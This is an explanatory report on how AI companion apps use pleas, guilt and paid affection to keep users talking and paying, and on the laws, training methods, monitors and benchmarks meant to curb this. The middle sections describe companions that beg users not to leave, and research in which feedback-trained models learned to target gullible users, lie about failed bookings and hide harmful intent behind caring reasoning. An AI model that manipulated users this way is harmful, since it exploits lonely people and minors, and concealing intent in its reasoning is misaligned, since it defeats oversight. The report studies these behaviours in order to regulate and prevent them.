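| Italian fine on Replika's maker, 2025 | Findings by a regulator | Privacy and age checks |
| State lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI, 2026 | Allegations in court | Safety, especially of children |
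| FTC subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Investigation | Safety incidents, safeguards and privacy |

Users who have only lost money would have trouble suing a company themselves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* explains that American law on compensation for injuries focuses on physical harm. Gamblers, for instance, rarely win when they sue casinos for exploiting an addiction. People with only emotional harm must show that a company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe harm and acted in a way that a civilized community would find intolerable. Users could also sue under state laws against unfair and deceptive practices. A company that fails to warn users of the risks might violate these laws, but no court has yet established this for AI companions.

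### The Match.com case

In an older case, from 2019, the FTC sued Match, a company that made money from apparent romantic interest on its dating site, Match.com. People could create a profile for free but had to subscribe to read their messages. Match emailed them to say somebody was interested in them, and the FTC alleged that it did so even when it had already flagged the sender as a likely scammer. By the agency's count, almost 500,000 people subscribed within a day of receiving an email advertising one of these fraudulent messages.

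The emails resemble some companion apps' sales methods, such as the unrequested voice messages that Muldoon and Parke describe, which users had to pay to hear. But the case is a weak precedent. In 2022 a judge dismissed the claims about the fake love interests because federal law protects websites from liability for what other people write on them. Match paid $14 million in 2025 to settle the remaining claims, including those about a misleading guarantee and a difficult cancellation process.

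A companion company would probably find it harder to use Match's defense, since the company's own AI system writes the messages. But most users of companion apps know they are talking to software, whereas Match's customers thought a real person might be waiting for them. The FTC would therefore have to show either that a companion had misled users about something else or that its appeals were unfair.

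### The clause California removed

California nearly restricted how AI companions keep people talking. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)*, the bill introduced in January 2025 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals. Companies would also have had to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). The first version protected only minors, but legislators later extended the clause to all users.

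Unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines and gacha games. They are less relevant to a character that pleads with the user at every goodbye, since the plea is predictable and hardly a reward. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) interpreted the clause broadly. Its example was a chatbot that sends an inactive user an unprompted "I miss you", which the analysis described as a way to make the user feel guilty enough to return.

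The rest of the clause could have covered almost anything that made a chatbot more appealing, including humor. Legislators removed it, though they could have narrowed it to particular kinds of pressure. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis of the September 4 version, begins its summary of the bill with a duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial. Legislators also removed the requirement for independent audits.

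The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Companies must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and they must take steps to prevent certain sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $1,000 minimum would make it worthwhile to sue over a $15 subscription, but the law doesn't prohibit a character from begging a user to buy one.

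California's SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243, first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it the same week he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill to limit children's access to companions. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, calls the outcome largely a victory for technology groups, which had lobbied hard on both bills. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said it had targeted "addictive engagement" as well as erotic content, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

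In 2026, AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots but dropped it after criticism from child safety advocates and other groups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Two more bills on AI companions, AB 2023 and SB 300, stalled on August 30 (CalMatters, *AB 2023*, 2026; CalMatters, *SB 300*, 2026).

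A third bill, SB 1119, became law on September 10. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. A time limit gives a character fewer chances to plead with a child, but the character could still plead just as the time runs out.

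### Washington's list of techniques

Washington's HB 2225 comes closest to a direct ban on using simulated needs to make money. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*. The law requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is under 18 or aim the chatbot at minors.

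The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that the House passed and the Senate later amended, gives eight examples. Besides romance, excessive praise and encouragement to keep secrets from parents, they include:

- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account;
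- prompting users to return for emotional support or companionship;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
- encouraging isolation from family and friends or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

IAPP's *A view from DC* confirms that the clause on spending is part of the enacted law. The clause would probably cover the quarrels on BIMOBIMO if the user were a known minor and the AI boyfriend told her to buy more messages to make up with him. If he only sulked while the company sold the messages on a separate screen, the company could argue that he had not asked for anything.

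The clause about distress describes the plea in De Freitas's experiment almost exactly, but it does not describe the more effective tactic, in which the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say. A hint does not simulate distress, so a regulator would have to argue that it discouraged the minor from taking a break or was manipulative in some way not on the list. The word "including" before the examples leaves room for the second argument.

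The bill exempts video game chatbots that can discuss only the game. It would therefore still allow a virtual pet of this kind to beg a child for paid food, although the British rules for games might forbid it. The bill also exempts voice assistants, but not devices that sustain a relationship with the user, so it would probably cover a talking toy marketed as a friend.

Washington's law gives adults much less protection than minors. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that adults will see a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is artificial, while minors will see one every hour. The law's procedure for dealing with suicidal users also applies to adults, but its ban on manipulative techniques does not.

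A child who gives a false age may not have that protection either, unless the company knows the child's real age or aims the chatbot at minors. A company that earns money from teenagers therefore has a reason not to investigate their ages too closely.

Oregon also passed a companion law in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that companies complying with SB 243 may still violate the Washington and Oregon laws, partly because both restrict manipulative engagement techniques. People can sue under either law, but LexBlog notes that only Oregon's sets a fixed amount of damages. Someone in Washington who lost the price of a subscription would therefore have less reason to sue than someone in Oregon.

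Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 for chatbots that people might reasonably expect to provide mental health therapy. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, it limits the use of these chatbots to advertise products. The law may not protect someone who confides in a virtual girlfriend instead. A bill in the US Congress would go much further and ban AI companions for minors.

### New York and China

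New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and protects adults as well as children. It requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. Its definition of a companion includes systems that ask unprompted questions about people's emotions, which is one of the ways companions build attachment, but the law regulates this mainly through reminders.

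In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, companies could not make emotional dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, or use "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. Parents would be able to limit their children's spending.

The draft dealt with ending a conversation more directly than the American laws do. A companion service would have to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct a user who wanted to. If the user asked to stop by pressing a button or typing certain words, the service would have to stop promptly. A character that replied to "I think I'll log off now" by continuing the conversation would probably violate this rule, whether it used guilt, curiosity or a friendly question. These protections would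 apply to adults too. But drafts can change a great deal before they take effect, as SB 243 did.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. For a companion's plea to violate the main ban, four things must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, or that is their aim.
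3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers adults, and the harm can be psychological or financial. Harm that builds up over time also counts, which matters for products that charge small amounts every month. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed, although it may accompany a listed vulnerability.

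The AI Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. It is less clear which of the Act's other duties apply to companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* considers whether a companion might count as a system for recognizing emotions, which would make it "high-risk" and subject to stricter rules. But the emotion-recognition category seems to cover mainly systems that analyze faces and other biometric data. If regulators treat companions as general-purpose AI instead, fewer limits apply.

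Rauh and colleagues want the EU to add AI services with significant potential to form relationships to its high-risk list. Companies would then have to assess the safety of these services before selling them, keep humans involved in oversight, and report serious incidents. Because the business depends on long and intimate use, the researchers doubt that a single warning that the character is artificial is enough.

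The researchers also recommend changes to consumer law. The terms of all five apps they tested implied that users were responsible for their own safety and for what the model produced. Four of the companies said they could change the terms immediately without notice. The researchers want the planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU law on manipulative online practices, to add AI services to the lists of unfair terms and practices. They think app stores should take some responsibility for protecting customers from the companion apps they distribute.

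The new act cannot bind companies until legislators adopt it, but Rauh and colleagues argue that regulators need not wait. Existing privacy law covers companies' failure to tell users their rights, and existing consumer law could cover at least some of the manipulative selling. Putting more companions in the high-risk category would create more paperwork but would not by itself ban them from pleading with users. A clear entry on the list of unfair practices would be more useful to a regulator who had a screenshot of such pleading.

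### A plea to renew

Suppose a user's subscription is about to run out. She has not mentioned leaving, but the character tells her, "I'll be so lonely if you don't renew." Whether the message is legal depends mainly on where she lives and how old she is.

From January 2027, the law will probably forbid the plea if she is a 15-year-old in Washington and the company knows her age. The clause about loneliness may not apply, because she has not said that she wants to stop talking, use the app less or delete her account. The spending clause fits better. The company could argue that the character described its feelings and did not present payment as necessary to the relationship, but that argument would be hard to believe if the character became unavailable when the subscription ended. Even if the argument succeeded, a court could still treat the plea as a manipulative technique, although it is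 not on the law's list.

If an AI companion tells a user that it will be lonely unless she renews her subscription, Washington's new restrictions on manipulation protect her only if she is a minor. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law would allow the plea whatever her age. The companion could even make the plea while giving the required disclosure that it is an AI.

The EU's AI Act covers a 40-year-old woman whose AI companion pleads with her to renew her subscription, but one monthly payment is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case would be stronger if similar pleas had led her to spend her savings over a year. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the pleas had changed her decisions, rather than her enjoyment of the character. China's draft rule on emotional traps would be similarly hard to apply, because renewing a subscription she enjoys may be reasonable.

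| Rule | Covers adults? | Names pleas of need? | Names obstruction of leaving? | Names purchases to keep the bond? | Forbids this plea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force | Yes, for some duties | No | No | No | No |
| New York's companion law, in force | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Washington's HB 2225, from January 2027 | Only for disclosure and self-harm rules | Yes, for minors | Partly, for minors | Yes, for minors | Probably, for known minors |
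| China's draft of December 2025 | Yes | Only as "emotional traps" | Yes | No | Possibly |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force | Yes | No | No | No | Only if significant harm is likely |

General consumer law could still apply in all these places. Europe's ban on aggressive selling probably fits a single plea better than the AI Act does, because the ban does not require significant harm. American regulators could argue that the plea was unfair, but they would face the difficulties that Ferguson raised over *Genshin Impact*.

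The case would be easier if the character said that it would be deleted unless she renewed, when the company actually kept former subscribers' accounts. That would be a false claim about the product, and laws against deception would protect her at any age. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk when its character makes a false claim than when it expresses a feeling, although the feeling may be just as effective.

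### Objections to the new rules

American companies can argue that limits on what a character says violate freedom of speech. Courts have treated video games as protected expression, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent games to minors, so even a law meant to protect children can be overturned. Whether the same protection applies to chatbots is less certain. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge declined to rule that its output was speech.

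Even if chatbot output is speech, the Constitution gives less protection to speech that proposes a sale. Washington's clause on spending should therefore be easier to defend than its clause on simulated loneliness, which could apply when nobody is selling anything. A law banning all sad or needy characters would be even harder to defend, since it would also restrict ordinary fiction.

Adults may also object that the state should not protect them from a character they chose. Some people enjoy jealous or dependent characters, and one of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed thought his companion was well worth $40. This is a good reason not to extend Washington's whole list to adults, because its ban on romance would remove much of what they pay for. The objection is weaker against a rule about payment, because an adult could still have a possessive virtual boyfriend if the law only stopped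 the character from asking for money to save the relationship.

Legislators also have limited evidence of harm. The California committee's analysis of SB 243 relied largely on a few terrible cases, including the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in Florida. When he talked of suicide, his Character.AI companion told him, "I would die if I lost you." The reply expressed need, but a frightened human friend might have said the same. The case is a strong argument for safety procedures but provides little evidence about pleas that sell subscriptions. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made no measurable difference to people's emotional health.

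Consumer law does not always require proof of harm, however, as the European and British ban on direct exhortations to children shows. Banning pleas for payment would also cost companies little if the pleas have little effect, and if they are very effective, there is more reason to restrict them.

The technology industry objected partly to the wording of SB 243. A coalition led by TechNet, a trade group, asked whether a chatbot that conducts practice job interviews would meet a user's "social needs" and so count as a companion. It also complained that general-purpose chatbots would have to follow rules meant for realistic characters, and that people could sue over a glitch that delayed a reminder.

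The committee replied that a practice interview is not normally a core social relationship, and that people also form intense attachments to ChatGPT. The second point is persuasive because most of the companions discussed on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI run on ChatGPT. But the coalition was right that vague rules make it hard for companies to know what to change. Washington's list of examples is clearer than the clause California deleted.

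Campaigners have the opposite complaint about laws that rely on disclosure. Knowing that a character is artificial may not stop people from responding to it, as with the children who met the robot Cog. Reminders may also come too late. A teenager who spent the typical two hours a day on Character.AI would not see California's three-hour reminder, even if they did all their chatting in one sitting.

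Disclosure may still help the minority of users who are confused about what they are talking to. The committee described a Belgian man who came to believe his chatbot was a real person before he took his own life. A reminder might have given him a reason to doubt the character, although nobody knows whether it would have prevented his death.

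## Training models not to use attachment

A language model can produce pleading messages even when it wasn't instructed to, so companies can't always comply with a law like Washington's by deleting a line from a script. Developers have to change what the model learns or check its output.

### Where the pleas come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including novels, film scripts and forum posts. Characters in stories often beg a departing lover to stay, so when a user says goodbye to a model playing a lover, begging is one of the more likely replies.

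Developers may strengthen this tendency by choosing dramatic training text. Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, gave its model extra training on novels. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues explain in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) that training on ordinary dialogue had made the replies "bland and uninteresting".

The character's description can also lead the model to plead with the user to stay. If the description calls her devoted and insecure, the model has to infer how a devoted, insecure woman would respond to a goodbye, even though the description never mentions one.

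Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its replies, usually from a single short conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that emotion, flattery and claims of unique understanding reliably win good ratings, so a model can learn to manufacture intimacy. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize models for users' well-being, calls flattery a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare.

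These causes are hard to separate afterwards. An OpenAI employee's essay, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, describes the behavior of the company's models as a mix of deliberate design decisions and the intended and unintended ways models generalize from them.

### Rewarding longer conversations

Some developers have aimed directly at engagement. Microsoft launched the companion XiaoIce in China in 2014 and judged it by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges before a conversation ends. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report an average of 23 and treat this measure as the reward the system should maximize.

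"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" presents one user's history as a success. After about two months, he preferred XiaoIce whenever he needed someone to talk to. When he told it that a woman had turned him down, it replied that someone had rejected it that day too.

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) treats long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to users. The longest session it reports in China lasted 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, or about one turn every 15 seconds. A session like that could equally be a sign that the user was unable to stop, or a prank.

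Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate the number of turns per conversation with replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?", so they averaged it over one to six months, reasoning that few people would return to a chatbot that bored them. They also gave XiaoIce practical skills that shortened conversations but made people trust it more. Averaging over months discourages tricks that drive users away, but not pleas that bring them back out of guilt, because those would raise the long-run average too.

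Chai Research trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking. The system worked in three steps:

1. The researchers labeled replies automatically, using a collection of 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest version, a reply was a success if the user sent another message and a failure if the conversation ended there.
2. A small "reward model" learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation.
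3. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

The simplest labeling rule marks a reply as a success if the user answers it and a failure if she closes the app. It therefore penalizes a character for wishing her goodnight before she leaves and rewards it for begging her to stay, even if she only types "sorry, I have to sleep".

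In live tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer. Irvine and colleagues also followed new users for 30 days to compare three reward models with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
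| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised this to about 13%.

Avoiding replies that users rejected improved retention twice as much as trying to get users to send another message, although it hardly lengthened conversations. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a commercial reason not to maximize conversation length alone. Much of the gain in retention may have come from better replies, which few people would object to.

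Irvine and colleagues did not report whether the reward model favored pleas. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. Chai may have changed its models by then, but the result is a reason to doubt that optimizing for engagement always produces the neediest characters.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer scores each reply with this formula, in which *w* is the weight given to engagement:

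reward = quality + *w* × further messages from the user

The quality scores below (out of 10) are invented. The message counts are averages from De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with the companion Jessie, after a neutral farewell and after a plea.

| Reply | Quality | Further messages | Reward if *w* = 0 | Reward if *w* = 1 | Reward if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye" | 8 | 0.23 | 8.00 | 8.23 | 9.15 |
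| "Don't leave me" | 5 | 0.93 | 5.00 | 5.93 | 9.65 |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out different replies, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the model tries these two replies equally often, the average reward at *w* = 1 is 7.08, so training reinforces "Goodbye". At *w* = 5 the average is 9.40, and training reinforces "Don't leave me". The switch happens where the two rewards are equal:

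8 + 0.23*w* = 5 + 0.93*w*, so *w* = 3 / 0.70 ≈ 4.3

A weight below 4 can still be unsafe. Jessie's hint that it had one more thing to say drew 3.60 further messages. If the hint has a quality score of 7, it outscores "Goodbye" once *w* passes about 0.3. At *w* = 1, the model would learn to keep users waiting by hinting at a secret instead of begging.

Setting *w* to zero solves the problem only if the quality score is sound. If raters are fond of the character and give "Don't leave me" 9 out of 10, training reinforces the plea even without an engagement term.

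### Learning from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model's only reward is users' approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. Almost all of the model's answers were safe at first, but it learned to encourage harmful behavior within a few rounds of training.

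The researchers then had only 2% of the simulated users reward bad advice, and described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them bad advice while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to do this when these users were not described as gullible.

When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An investigator who read that reasoning to find a motive would mostly have found expressions of concern.

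These experiments did not involve real people or pleas to stay. But the same process could teach a companion to plead only with users on whom pleas work. An audit that relies on simulated new users, like the one by De Freitas and colleagues, could then miss the pleading.

### Changing the reward

The simplest remedy is to leave engagement out of the reward. Williams and colleagues' results show that this is not enough if developers still train on approval from users who like being flattered or needed.

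Developers could collect ratings after weeks of use rather than minutes. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models lost most of their early lead in engagement within a month, so a developer who relies on first-session ratings will overestimate how much people will enjoy a very warm model later.

Chai's 30-day test shows that a company can wait for results, but Chai measured whether users came back. Training on that outcome would still reward a model for making users feel guilty. A developer who wanted to avoid this could ask users whether they were glad they had spent the time, or whether they were seeing their friends as often as before.

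Training directly on distant outcomes is also technically difficult. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable. For now, developers may find it easier to use delayed ratings to choose between finished models.

A more targeted remedy is to penalize the model for showing need when a user tries to leave. In the example with *w* = 5, a penalty of 3 cuts the reward for "Don't leave me" to 6.65, below the 9.15 for "Goodbye". But the hint shows no need, so the penalty doesn't apply and its reward stays at 25.

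Williams and colleagues saw a similar substitution in a simulated booking service. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

The researchers also mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the chatbot therapist's harmful advice, but they improved its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A company that relied on those tests could wrongly believe it had fixed the problem.

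A penalty is more likely to work if the developer also removes the engagement term. At *w* = 0, the hint earns 7 and "Goodbye" earns 8, so training does not favor replacing one hook with another.

### Steering the model and checking its replies

Developers can also change a model's behavior without changing its reward, for example with steering vectors like those of Kirk and colleagues. In a preliminary study, steering changed how relationship-seeking the replies were, with little loss of coherence.

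Kirk and colleagues' vector changed several traits at once, so turning it down far enough to stop the pleas could also remove much of what people enjoy. A developer could train a narrower vector on pairs of replies that differ only in whether the character accepts a goodbye, but they did not test one. A company could also steer in the opposite direction to make a character persistently clingy, because a steered model largely keeps its manner when users ask for a different one.

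A second model could also check replies before users see them. Chai already had most of what this requires, because its app drafted four replies and used a reward model to choose among them. The same setup could reject any draft in which the companion pleads with the user. Checking might slow the app down, and Irvine and colleagues found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3% and two seconds by 6%. Those losses are small compared with the gains Chai made by choosing replies for engagement.

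Recognizing manipulation is the harder problem. The models that Williams and colleagues used as judges could spot open encouragement of harmful behavior but sometimes missed subtler manipulation. A plea to stay is fairly easy to recognize, but "Before you go, how did your exam end up?" could be an attempt to keep the user talking or ordinary politeness.

A second model might do better by looking for patterns across many messages. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 114 conversations, donated by 110 adults from Replika and Character.AI, for 14 signs that a user was relying on the companion too much. Open models detected 12 of these signs satisfactorily. Such a monitor would detect users' dependence rather than characters' pleas, but an app could use it to decide when a character should be especially careful.

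At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63% of the conversations (about 72), while observable harm appeared in only about 12. Even if all 12 were among the 72, about 60 conversations with signs showed no observable harm. An app that intervened at every sign would mostly interrupt people who seemed to be fine. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to signs that recur and build on one another.

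A second model could also warn the user about a plea instead of blocking it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which studies agents that help people detect manipulation, cites earlier research in which people recognized manipulative designs and still felt influenced by them. Blocking a plea is therefore likely to protect users better than warning them about it.

### What developers promise and measure

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company intends to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In the example, this is close to promising to set *w* to zero. But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders cannot inspect the reward.

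OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, and defaults, which users and companies building on OpenAI's models can change. Tone is a default, so a companion company could instruct a model to act needy as long as it stayed within the hard rules, which include extra protections for under-18s. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach them behavior that departs from it.

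In the essay, the employee had promised more tests of how ChatGPT affects people emotionally. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces one called Emotional Reliance, in which a language model checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The addendum compares the default model from August 2025 with an October update. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, and that OpenAI's tests found 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies after the update. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, so the figure measures progress toward the company's own standard.

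*SpecEval* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution" of principles. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or optimize for engagement or reliance. Claude may give emotional support, but Anthropic wants it to show that it cares about the person's other sources of support too.

Companion companies have made weaker commitments, and the terms of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested made users responsible for the model's output. Chai's paper is unusually open about how a companion company trains its model, but the training it describes is designed to increase engagement.

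### Benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. DarkBench (2025), one of the first in this area, found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog*.

For *INTIMA*, a study of companionship, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent four models 368 test messages based on Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. When a user said that the AI was the only one who truly understood them, Google's Gemma replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Claude also said it was glad, but encouraged the user to look after their human relationships.

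Researchers usually have other models judge the replies. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three such judges to apply INTIMA's measures, and the three ratings all differed in only about 1.6% of cases, though judges that agree can still miss the same things.

EUDAIMONIA, which Huang and colleagues first released in May 2026 and have since extended to models from that September, uses 969 opening messages based on real conversations with ChatGPT. It checks replies for nine kinds of behavior, including expressing emotions, claiming a human life, offering the AI as a replacement for other people, and using "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation or foster dependence.

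Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok-4.7 did best, failing 13.8% of the checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Grok-3, which came only 19 months before Grok-4.7, failed 67.3%, so a company can improve quickly. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which companion companies can run and modify themselves, stayed at around 60%.

These percentages do not show how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose messages that had led older models to fail, and some of the checks cover fairly mild behavior, such as using "we" to include the AI among humans. The benchmark also tests a model's default behavior, so a low failure rate for Grok-4.7 is little evidence of how Ani, the flirtatious companion xAI also sells, behaves.

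Longer conversations were harder. On a separate set of conversations with two to five turns, Grok-4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%. Huang and colleagues have kept this set private so that developers cannot train on it. Letting a model think for longer before answering made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate stayed between 30.8% and 31.6% across four thinking allowances.

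This improvement contrasts with Kirk and colleagues' finding that models released between 2023 and 2025 became more relationship-seeking by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The two studies measured different things, which may explain some of the contrast. But developers may also have changed their approach, since the lowest failure rate on EUDAIMONIA halved between April and September 2026.

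*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a much wider range of effects, from learning to privacy. The simulated users had instructions to keep pressing for a bad answer. Under this pressure, the models showed the helpful behavior in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1%. They did worst at avoiding psychological harms, at 44.6%.

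The models encouraged dependence more often with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used matching scenarios for the two age groups, so different topics are unlikely to explain the gap. This is a poor result for companies that will soon have to protect minors in particular.

### Jealous characters and cold replies

Training and steering can prevent a companion from playing a difficult character even for people who want one. Huang and colleagues treat their rules as defaults that an informed adult can override, for example by asking for role-play. A companion playing a jealous boyfriend could then sulk about a rival in the story but stop when the user really wants to go to bed.

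The model would have to tell real goodbyes from role-played ones. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 of their 155 transcripts because these consisted entirely of role-play, in which a user's words may not reflect how they feel. The lead authors identified these by hand. An automatic monitor would have to make the same distinction during the conversation, and the study did not test whether one could.

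Making every character colder would avoid the problem but would be worse for users. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt better understood by relationship-seeking models, rating them about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. On EUDAIMONIA, a model can fail a check just by presenting itself as a source of comfort to someone in distress. Since feeling heard seems to explain much of the relief that companions give lonely people, a model with a perfect score might withhold some of what helps them. A company that made its characters noticeably colder could also lose customers to one that did not.

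A warm companion that never claims to need anyone and always accepts a goodbye may still foster dependence, and could become the only one a user talks to. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines people's use of chatbots for mental health support, argues that attachment is a predictable result of optimizing for warmth, responsiveness and continued use. It also argues that a chatbot that is always available, never tires and needs nothing in return can gradually draw people away from friends and therapy.

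## Limits on product design and payment

A company that trains its model carefully may still not know what a character will say to a lonely user. It has more control over the rest of the app, including what the payment screen shows, which information reaches the model, when notifications go out and how users cancel. Limits on these features don't depend on what the model writes, and an inspector can check many of them by using the app as a paying customer.

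### Keeping the character away from payment

One limit would keep the character out of the company's selling. The character would never mention, ask for or react to a payment, and it would not appear on any screen that sells something. The company would keep billing information out of the text it sends to the model, so that the character's replies could not depend on whether a user's subscription was about to end. If a user asked the character about prices, the app would open an ordinary help page.

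This limit would stop Replika from showing the companion behind its subscription screens and from having it express pleasure at purchases. It would also stop companies from selling upgrades to a character's feelings. Rauh and colleagues found that Paradot promised paying users a "smarter, more emotionally aware" companion. That promise could make people feel that the character they already know cares less than it would if they paid.

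A company could get around the rule without the character mentioning money, for example by having the character complain of the cold while the shop sells a jacket. The rule therefore has to cover any need the character displays that only a purchase relieves, like the hunger of the British regulator's hypothetical seagull. Message limits create a similar problem. The woman on BIMOBIMO used up her free messages in quarrels with her AI boyfriend. An app could avoid this by charging a flat monthly price or by letting people finish a conversation after they reach the limit.

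Users who enjoy giving presents would lose the character's thanks for things they bought, but they could still give it free gifts, such as a drawing or a song. The experiments on pleas did not measure purchases, so they cannot show how much revenue companies would lose.

### Random draws and paid affection

Under a second limit, an app would sell a scene or an outfit at a fixed price instead of selling a chance to get it. Spending would also not affect how affectionate a character was. Linky would have to drop its gacha draws, and *Love and Deepspace* would have to sell its romantic scenes directly.

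The game *Heroes of the Storm* made a similar change in March 2019, when it stopped selling loot boxes but still let players buy particular items. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared 112 players' reported spending in the month before the change with their reported spending about two months later. Average monthly spending fell from $84 to $48 among the 15 problem gamblers and stayed at about $8.50 among the 59 players with no gambling problems.

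Those averages imply that the whole group's spending fell by about 22%, which gives a rough idea of what the change might cost a company. But that fall could be due to chance, and the study had no comparison group of players whose game kept its loot boxes. Players may also have lost interest in the game for other reasons.

Fixed prices would not remove every kind of pressure. A company could still exploit people's fear of missing out by offering a scene for only three days, or let people earn affection slowly for free and charge them to speed it up. Some players would be worse off, since anyone who would have won a favorite character on the first draw would now pay full price.

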